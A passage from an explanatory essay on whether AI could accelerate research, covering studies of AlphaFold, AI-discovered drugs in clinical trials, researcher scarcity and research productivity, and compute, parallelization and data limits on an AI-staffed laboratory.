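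Other economists disagree about whether AlphaFold led scientists to study new proteins or return to familiar ones. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold could predict confidently. When it could predict all of a protein's structure confidently, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and repeat studies of proteins that already had one rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Many of the extra experiments recorded things AlphaFold2 could not predict, such as other shapes a protein takes or how it binds to another molecule. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, are more hopeful. They used the same public archive and report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped.

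These findings conflict less than they seem to. A comparison between proteins can show laboratories moving towards the well-predicted ones even when the total hardly changes, as Hill and Stein found. A decline can also stop without turning into growth. Whichever finding is right about the direction of change, none of the three studies found an increase in laboratory output nearly as large as the fall in the cost of a structure.

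### AI-designed drugs in trials

Companies have also used AI to choose or design the drugs themselves. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests whether the drug shows signs of working in patients, and Phase III is meant to confirm this in a larger group.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, puts the historical average at 40% to 65%. It also reports that the same analysis found a Phase II success rate of about 40%, roughly in line with other drugs. If the Phase II rate is 40% for both groups, the chance of passing both phases rises from 16–26% to 32–36%, so a company would need somewhat fewer candidates for each drug that reached Phase III.

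The pattern fits Scannell and Bosley's model. AI seems good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, for which researchers have plenty of data. No one has yet shown that it can choose a better way to attack a disease, which is what Phase II tests. But only 67 of the 6,147 drugs in development in that analysis were AI-discovered, and few of those had finished Phase II. The companies may also have targeted well-understood proteins, which would improve the results regardless of how they designed the molecules.

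The developers of rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for a lung disease, wrote in 2025 that no AI-discovered drug had yet completed Phase III. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reports that Generate:Biomedicines began a Phase III trial of an AI-engineered antibody in December 2025. Insilico Medicine registered a 320-patient Phase III trial of rentosertib in July 2026, with an estimated start at the end of August. Results from either trial would be the first good evidence of whether drugs developed with AI can win approval.

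The length of trials limits how much sooner drugs can reach patients. The times vary between drugs, but suppose one spends four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and review. By Amdahl's law, instant laboratory work would bring it to patients only 1.5 times faster. Better predictions could have a larger effect on cost, since failed drugs account for most research spending. If two candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would still spend eight years in trials and review.

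### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, accepts much of this and still expects an enormous acceleration. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Very capable AI would likewise be limited by the speed of cells and animals, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and physics.

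Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These systems would direct experiments and invent methods as well as analyse data. He guesses they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei bases this guess on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than access to experiments. Some discoveries also came late. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Because most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many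 AI systems could pursue them at once, and he thinks the rate could rise at least tenfold. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

The step from discoveries to overall progress is less certain than the forecast suggests. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while everything else continues at its old pace. Overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast if the two halves simply add up, but only 1.8 times as fast if each half needs the other, as in a weak-link model. Amodei gets a tenfold speedup in overall progress by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the discoveries.

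His examples also come from discoveries that succeeded. Biologists in the 1980s knew of CRISPR, but also of thousands of other curiosities that led nowhere. They would have needed experiments as well as insight to tell CRISPR from the rest, even though in hindsight it seems to have needed only someone clever enough to use it.

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to how little most drugs help. An average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and measuring such a small benefit takes a huge study. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which were highly effective, in nine months. Amodei expects AI to find more drugs that work that well, and perhaps to build laboratory tests or simulations that better predict patients' responses, so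 that drugs need fewer rounds of trials.

Scannell's essay on Eroom's law, which is not a reply to Amodei, gives reasons to doubt this. AI that learns from patterns needs plenty of data resembling the problem at hand. For the diseases that still lack good treatments, those data are poor, partly because they come from the same laboratory tests that have failed to find drugs. Better data are expensive and take time to produce. Drug researchers were also already using computers during the decades in which Eroom's law held. Scannell therefore expects AI to help with chemistry but to have only a modest effect on the industry's output in the near term.

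His argument is strong against AI that analyses existing data, as most of the systems drug companies have used so far do. Amodei envisions AI that would decide which data to collect and design better ways of collecting them. Both men think better laboratory tests are among the most valuable things researchers could produce, but they disagree about whether far more intelligence could produce such tests quickly. No existing trial result or study of AlphaFold can settle that, because none involved AI of the kind Amodei describes.

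The Covid vaccines are also a favourable example for him because infections were so common in 2020 that a trial could count enough of them within a few months. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait for healthy people to start losing their memory, however well the drug works. They could finish sooner if a blood test or scan reliably showed early on who would become ill, but someone would first have to follow patients for years to show that the test was reliable. Amodei sees the same difficulty with drugs against ageing, and thinks researchers may most need a reliable early measure of ageing.

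## Whether trained researchers were scarce

A shortage of capable people might explain some of the delays in cotton, chips and drugs, but money, equipment or data were often short at the same time. Studies of researchers separate these causes better. Some track how long inventors train and how many people they work with. Others use sudden events, such as the arrival of refugee scientists, to see whether a field produces more when it gains people or money.

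### Longer training and narrower experts

Benjamin Jones, whose model of weak links in research appeared earlier, argues that progress itself makes training harder. Every researcher starts out knowing nothing and learns at a limited pace, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2008) describes two ways to cope. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can master a smaller area, which makes them depend on colleagues. He illustrates this dependence with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their plan into a working chip. An engineer called Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

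Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents do not give inventors' ages, so he searched a website of public records by name and postcode and found birth dates for about 55,000 people.

| Measure | Change | Fields with the same trend |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years a decade | 29 of 36 |
| Chance that an inventor working alone changes field between patents | Down about 6% a decade | 34 of 36 |
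| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 | 36 of 36 |

The team figures are the most reliable. The inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample. He also counted only people who first appeared in the data after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35, because older inventors who seemed new might have patented before the records began.

He then compared fields by how much earlier knowledge their patents built on, counting the patents that each one cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields worked in larger teams and changed field less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones explains this by career choice. If drug research took five more years of study than toy design and paid no better over a lifetime, few people would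 choose it, so people in deeper fields study for about as long and learn a narrower part of their field. The method may exaggerate how similar the ages are, since an average of ages between 25 and 35 can't be far from 30. However, Jones reports the same result for other age ranges.

Later starts have reduced research time relatively little. An inventor who begins at 29 and stops at 60 works for 31 years. If the starting age rose by 0.66 years a decade for half a century, later inventors would have 3.3 fewer years, a loss of about 11%. Narrow expertise could do more harm, but how much depends on how well specialists work together, which Jones's data do not measure.

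### Larger teams and Brooks's law

Research papers show the same growth in teams over a longer period. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment may explain this in particle physics, but mathematicians need very little equipment and their teams grew too. The share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. In the social sciences, that share rose from 17.5% to 51.5%.

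Specialisation explains the larger teams in these fields better than cheaper communication does, although customs about who counts as an author may also have changed. *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2026) found that collaboration between economists at different institutions declined through the twentieth century and rose only in the twenty-first. If cheap long-distance contact had been the main reason for larger teams in economics, such collaboration should have grown much earlier.

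Larger teams have a cost. This is the point of Brooks's law, the lesson from late software projects mentioned earlier. The people who understand a project have to stop and teach the newcomers, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. The number of pairs among n people is

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague.

| People | Pairs | Hours each person spends with colleagues | Hours the team has left for other work |
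|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 190 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 24.5 | 775 |

A team of fifty would get less done than a team of forty. Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If the fifty people split into ten groups of five, and only the group leaders talk across groups, the number of pairs who talk to each other falls from 1,225 to 145. The leaders then have to pass on everything that matters, and someone may spend a month on a problem that another group has already solved.

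Most research papers have far too few authors for the number of pairs among them to matter much. The coordination specialists need is more likely to be finding someone with the missing skill and explaining the problem to a person with different training. A list of authors would show little of that work.

### Why research productivity fell

If researchers train for longer and depend more on one another, each of them should contribute less to growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, measured this contribution as

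research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

For the American economy, the growth rate is total factor productivity growth. The effective number of researchers is national spending on research and similar investments, divided by the pay of men with at least a bachelor's degree. A country that spends $50 billion when such men earn $50,000 has a million effective researchers, however many it employs. The measure counts money spent on equipment as if it had paid for people.

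On this measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or slowed. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes Bloom and colleagues' summary that research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, it would fall roughly fourteenfold over 50 years. Losing 11% of working life to longer training could explain hardly any of that decline.

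Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) offer an alternative explanation in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, arguing that the average researcher became less able. The share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s. If many of the most able candidates were already researchers, those who joined later would have been weaker on average.

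Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. People who left research earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less able than the average researcher. Researchers' pay had also become more unequal since 1960, as it would if a wider range of people were doing the job. From these patterns, Ekerdt and Wu estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The main cause was the expansion of college education, since the share of graduates who went into research declined.

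If a research workforce quadruples while average ability halves, effective effort only doubles, so counting heads overstates how much harder ideas have become to find. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting for this raises the long-run growth predicted by standard models by a factor of 1.85, or about half a percentage point a year in one model. In Charles Jones's idea production function, a correction of that size would raise φ for the American economy from −2 to about −0.6. Each doubling of technology would then triple the research effort needed for steady growth, instead of multiplying it by eight. Average ability should stop falling once the share of people in research stops rising.

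The 49% figure is uncertain because pay is an imperfect guide to ability and can become more unequal for unrelated reasons. Ekerdt and Wu's data on people changing jobs also do not go back to the 1960s. Their model assumes that the population's range of ability stayed the same, so better schools or health could have offset some of the decline.

More direct evidence points the same way. In a July supplement, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared aptitude test scores from two national surveys of young people, which began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for patent year. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could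 explain part of that gap, because newer inventors may need longer to become good.

Teresa Fort and her co-authors dispute the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they followed American companies for more than four decades and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and remain about as good at turning those ideas into growth. Their evidence includes patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues looked at growth across the economy. Both could be right if a typical patent now covers a smaller advance, or if one company's new product mainly takes customers from another.

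### What extra research money bought

These long trends do not show whether employers wanted more researchers than they could find. A better test is whether a larger research budget pushes up researchers' pay.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the US government spent more on R&D, scientists' pay rose significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay increases the number of scientists only slightly. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on Goolsbee's findings. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising in every field.

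Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. This implies that roughly $23 to $33 of every extra $100 in public funding went to higher pay for the same work. Computer makers with no government contracts also had to pay more for electrical engineers, so they could afford less research.

So physicists and aeronautical engineers seem to have been scarce. But at least two-thirds of the extra money still bought more research, which means funding had been a limit too. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by graduates' pay, so they overstate its growth if scientists' pay rose faster than that of other graduates.

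Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, discusses the choice governments then face between paying for more research projects, which increases the demand for scientists, and paying for more training, which increases the supply only once the students graduate.

### Refugee chemists and Soviet mathematicians

When skilled people immigrate for political reasons, economists can observe an increase in supply that local employers did not cause. Two such migrations had very different effects.

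In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. It extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, examined 166 patent categories in which German or Austrian academic chemists had been active. The émigrés had patented in 60 of them. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in those 60 relative to the other 106.

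The émigrés might have ended up in fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have known they would have to leave. This raised the estimate to 71%. The figure may be larger because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

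Americans who already worked in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. The increase in patenting came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories. This partly answers the doubt that Schmookler's evidence for demand-led invention may only show a booming field drawing inventors away from another, though some of the newcomers could still have come from outside chemistry. People who shared patents with an émigré became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s. The delay before they became so active fits the time it takes to learn a field.

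A few dozen chemists could have had such a large effect only if their expertise was scarce and the United States had people and laboratories ready to use it. The exact size of the effect is less certain. The estimate fell most when Moser and colleagues accounted for trends that had begun before the émigrés arrived. The dismissals also damaged German chemistry in the same fields, which may have left openings for American inventors even without the émigrés' help.

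The other arrival followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive. More of them moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing, and they became less likely to write a "home run" paper. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but the paper found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased total output.

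If a shortage of talented mathematicians had been limiting total output, adding about 300 should have raised it noticeably. Moser and colleagues suggest that Soviet and American mathematicians were competing for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. If a department with 20 posts hires three Soviet mathematicians, it has three fewer posts for Americans, so it gains only the difference in quality between the people it hired and those it would otherwise have hired.

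Publications may understate what mathematics gained, though. If journals print a fixed number of papers, published output can't grow much even when mathematicians prove more theorems. Patent offices don't limit how many patents they grant, so an equal increase in useful work would be easier to detect in chemistry.

Neither study found that newcomers made people already in the field more productive. But émigré chemists drew new people into their fields, whereas Soviet mathematicians pushed some Americans out.

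### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examines the opposite case, the loss of a scientist, by studying the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. For a scientist with 50 collaborators, that loss equals the output of 2.5 to 4 collaborators, in addition to the scientist's own.

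MIT News reported that the decline began several years after the death and did not affect projects already under way, so disruption can't be the main reason for it. According to UC San Diego's announcement of the results, the decline was greater for collaborators whose research was closer to the star's. Working nearby or knowing the star well mattered less. This pattern suggests that collaborators had lost a source of ideas that other people could not fully replace.

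But a later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), found that when leading life scientists died early, people who had never collaborated with them published more papers in their fields. The working version covers 452 of these scientists and puts the increase at 8.6%. These papers were more likely than usual to be highly cited, and many came from scientists who had not worked in the field before.

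So capable people had been available but had not entered the field while the star was alive. They may have lacked grants or a good chance of publication, or preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. Each star was a hard-to-replace source of ideas for people who shared his or her approach, but had apparently also discouraged people with different approaches.

### Why neither shortage explains every field

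The evidence for a shortage of trained researchers is strongest in American defence research and in the branches of chemistry where the émigrés worked. The evidence for a shortage of positions is strongest in mathematics after 1992, and the life sciences show signs of both shortages.

Part of the reason is that some fields can expand more easily than others. A chemical company can pay a new inventor out of the profits from her inventions, but a mathematics department depends on a university budget that does not rise when better candidates apply. The émigré chemists also brought knowledge that others could learn and build on, while the Americans who lost out to Soviet mathematicians were already experts in the same topics.

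Scarcity also depends on the time span. The number of trained physicists hardly changes within a year or two, so extra money quickly raises their pay. Over 20 years, higher pay can attract more students, and universities can create more posts. Moser and colleagues followed patents until 1970, long enough for the émigrés' American collaborators to learn a field and build careers in it, much of which happened after 1940.

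None of these studies measured how fast researchers thought, but they suggest where faster thinking would have helped. A defence physicist who thought twice as fast could have done much of the work of a second physicist, without anyone having to train the second one for years or compete to hire her. In the 1990s, a mathematician who thought twice as fast might mainly have got a university post that would otherwise have gone to a slower rival. AI mathematicians would not need university posts, but people would still need time to read their proofs.

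## What would limit a laboratory staffed by AI researchers

If AI could do everything a human AI researcher does, including choosing problems and judging results, an AI company would no longer have to hire or train researchers. It would still need chips for experiments, time for the experiments to finish, data to learn from and a way to divide the work. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people in the field named computing power as a limit in 11 cases and data in five.

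Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 was already experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The remaining 10% went into the final training of models that OpenAI released.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

A researcher who plans carefully may learn from one experiment what a careless colleague learns from ten. To that extent, labour can substitute for compute. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, more researchers will only lengthen the queue for chips.

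Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which description is closer to the truth. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their method relies on prices. If companies do their research as cheaply as they can, the way they responded to changing prices reveals the elasticity of substitution, σ:

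log(research compute per employee) = σ × log(pay / price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Chips became far cheaper relative to staff over the period, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on chips, as they would if compute could do part of a researcher's job.

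Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computations. An experiment on a leading model needs more compute as the models grow. If chips halve in price while the newest model needs ten times as much computation, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Experiments counted this way became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers cannot do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments have to grow together.

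The difference determines whether software alone could sustain acceleration. If the elasticity is below one and experimental compute is fixed, research effort approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ, the exponent for how past discoveries affect new ones, is above one. But then a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, acceleration only requires that φ and λ (the exponent on research effort) add up to more than one, which is equivalent to r exceeding one.

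The data can't show which estimate is right, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds constant the number of full-size experiments each company could run, even though the second calculation is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. The ratio is also in doubt, because an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, although the two sources may define these categories differently. An error of the same size every year would not affect the results, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

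The first estimate, 2.58, is also less certain than it looks. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They call this qualitatively similar, but any value below one implies a ceiling, though a very high one. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so a true value below one is quite possible.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. This would be expensive, but using AI agents as the staff would cost less. Asking managers how much more they could achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both would cost even less.

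### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Before those estimates appeared, Epoch AI had used an elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. If labour and compute start with equal weight, that elasticity limits AI software progress to about six times its present pace, even with unlimited researchers. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

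He thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible. With unlimited and extremely capable researchers, a company could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of its software. It could also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He also points out that the manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Those estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at the company.

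These are judgements about a situation nobody has observed. His most important argument relies less on judgement. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. It can also run twice as many experiments without adding chips, provided the models in those experiments stay equally capable. Both inputs then double, and in Whitfill and Wu's formula that doubles research effort whatever the elasticity is.

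The argument fails if useful experiments have to be close in size to the leading models. Better software gets more out of each computation in both the experiments and the leading models, so it does not increase the number of full-size experiments that can be run. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He adds that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the previous ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of chips.

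That history is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence that large experiments hardly matter, because the number of researchers also grew quickly and progress might have been faster still with more chips. The world's supply of chips is also a poor guide to what the leading companies had. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company's capacity for full-size experiments stayed constant, while Davidson thinks the world's capacity fell. Better records of how companies used their chips would help test both views.

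There is also evidence that small experiments can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues report research by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 98-fold and eightfold. A laboratory that tested only on small models would have undervalued many of its best ideas.

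Scale might also limit how much good ideas help once AI has found them. In an extreme illustration by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more training compute.

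Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, so chips would become a serious limit only after a large increase in AI labour. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year without new hardware.

The supply of chips would not stay fixed for longer than that. Davidson and colleagues simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy, using their model of linked research fields. In this simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, partly because higher output funds more research.

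### Limits on working in parallel

Doubling the number of factories can double car production, but doubling the number of researchers adds no discoveries if the new researchers only repeat the others' work. Trammell (2026) starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report from Epoch AI. Standard growth models allow for some duplication, but they also imply that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time. As a counterexample, Trammell considers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. However many engineers were hired, they would still need time to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

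He adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning everything that helps researchers divide work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. In simplified form, his model is

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, the amount the laboratory can use in parallel)

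If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can use only 100,000 productively, another million would add nothing, but a method that let it use 200,000 would double its effective research.

Over time, the laboratory's progress depends on how quickly that ceiling rises. Suppose the ceiling already limits the laboratory, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last but also doubles the number of AI researchers. The first doubling in the table takes 12 months.

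| Rise in the parallel ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | First doubling | Second | Third | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 9.0 months | 6.8 months | Acceleration as fast as if there were no ceiling |
| 1.7 times | 12 months | 10.6 months | 9.3 months | Slower acceleration |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady growth |

Trammell finds the same three possibilities in his model. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates alone can't establish this. Those rates show how quickly ideas became harder to find when, in his view, laboratories usually lacked researchers rather than ways to use them. He doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling would rise, and says hardly anyone has studied it.

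He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

### How AI teams would differ from human ones

AI researchers should be easier to add to a project than human ones. Brooks's law holds partly because experienced people have to spend time teaching newcomers, but a new copy of an AI can start with everything the original knows about the project. Copies can also share code and complete records of experiments. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines replace people. An AI researcher also won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell notes that this could speed up progress considerably in some growth models.

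Agents that share a record still have to read it. Suppose 10,000 agents each write a 500-word summary of their work every day. If every agent reads every summary, together they read 50 billion words a day. Dividing them into groups would help, as it does with people, but some agent would then have to decide which results to pass on.

Copies of an AI researcher also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Companies could train AI researchers to think differently from each other. Trammell expects them eventually to become more varied than human teams, but they are currently much less varied.

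*Does AI speed up research?* illustrates a similar weakness with a person and a robot who have each picked four apples. The robot can reach only the low ones, so it has left its tree in a different state and can't simply take over from the person. The essay estimated that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work. Running an agent twice does not produce two weeks' worth, because the second run finds much the same improvements as the first. More capable agents would find improvements that these miss, so this is evidence about the AI of early 2026, not about AI that can do everything a researcher does. It still shows why a company can't measure its research workforce by counting copies of an agent.

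### The time that training takes

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but each experiment still takes time. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and every step starts from the result of the one before. A run of a million steps at five seconds each takes 58 days. Extra chips shorten the run only if they make each step faster or allow fewer, larger steps.

Suppose a company spends two months on the research for each new model and four months training it. If AI made the research instant, a new model would arrive every four months instead of every six. By Amdahl's law, the company would develop models only 1.5 times as fast.

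However, the four months are partly a choice. With software ten times as efficient, the company could train an equally capable model in about 12 days. In the past, companies have mostly trained more capable models instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, even though better software reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman that the leading training runs will stop getting longer by around 2027. They also cite a 2023 paper in which Davidson and three co-authors argued that companies can improve AI significantly without expensive retraining.

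To move quickly, a laboratory could run many short experiments on small models and train a large model only occasionally. This would help most with improvements that show up quickly in small models. If an idea works only after months of training at full scale, thinking faster can help researchers choose which idea to try, but they still have to wait for the training run to finish.

### Data from outside the laboratory

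Some answers take longer because they depend on events in the world. For example, finding out whether an AI can run a company well for two years may require letting it run one for that long.

AI can generate its own data where it can easily check the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess with about four hours of training on simulated games, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts. An AI can also write thousands of mathematics problems, attempt them and keep the solutions that pass a check. Much of AI research takes place on computers, so many people expect AI to automate it before other work.

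Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that this is enough even for AI research. He told Transformer that the job includes skills people learn from experience, such as judging which ideas are promising, managing dozens of research programmes and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, an AI would first need months of recordings, the first attempt to use them would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

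Davidson replies that AI could learn to need less data. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If AI learned as efficiently, a little real experience in each field might be enough. The 20 hours don't include the more than 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how people and objects move, but the example still shows that driving can be learned without millions of hours behind the wheel.

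Researchers also disagree about how much past algorithmic progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", including better filtering of the text that models learn from. If so, AI that invents better algorithms might soon run out of useful data. Anson Ho and colleagues argue instead that most algorithmic advances help models learn more from the data they have. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering probably gives a one-time gain, but that companies can keep producing data for later stages of training, and that AI can help produce it.

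According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and some guesses put the share of their compute used to produce data internally at around 20%. But experts are harder to hire in large numbers. Peter McIntyre's company builds simulated tasks for training AI to resist attacks hidden in its instructions. He says the work depends on a small number of people who are very good at devising such attacks, and that trying to expand too quickly produces poor material.

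Reed's objection is strongest for work outside AI companies. It is harder to assess for the skills he lists inside those companies, because an AI running experiments would learn for itself which ideas succeed. It would learn only as fast as the experiments finished, so in that case the shortage of data would come from a shortage of compute and time. Software research could also speed up while AI remained poor at jobs for which it lacked experience. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a compatible argument, that automating research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

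### A thousand times more research labour

The formula that Whitfill and Wu use shows how much depends on the elasticity. Let L be research labour and C experimental compute, both equal to 1 at the start and with equal weight:

research effort = (0.5 × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.5 × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Research effort also starts at 1. Now L rises to 1,000 and C stays at 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5, this is the earlier formula for two equally important tasks, 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L). If C stays at 1, raising labour (L) from 1 to 1,000 almost doubles research effort, from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 1.998.

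With an elasticity of 1.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is 1/3. The compute term is 0.5, and the labour term is half the cube root of 1,000, or 5. Cubing their sum, 5.5, gives 166.4.

The middle column of the table uses the lower end of the range that Davidson considers most likely.

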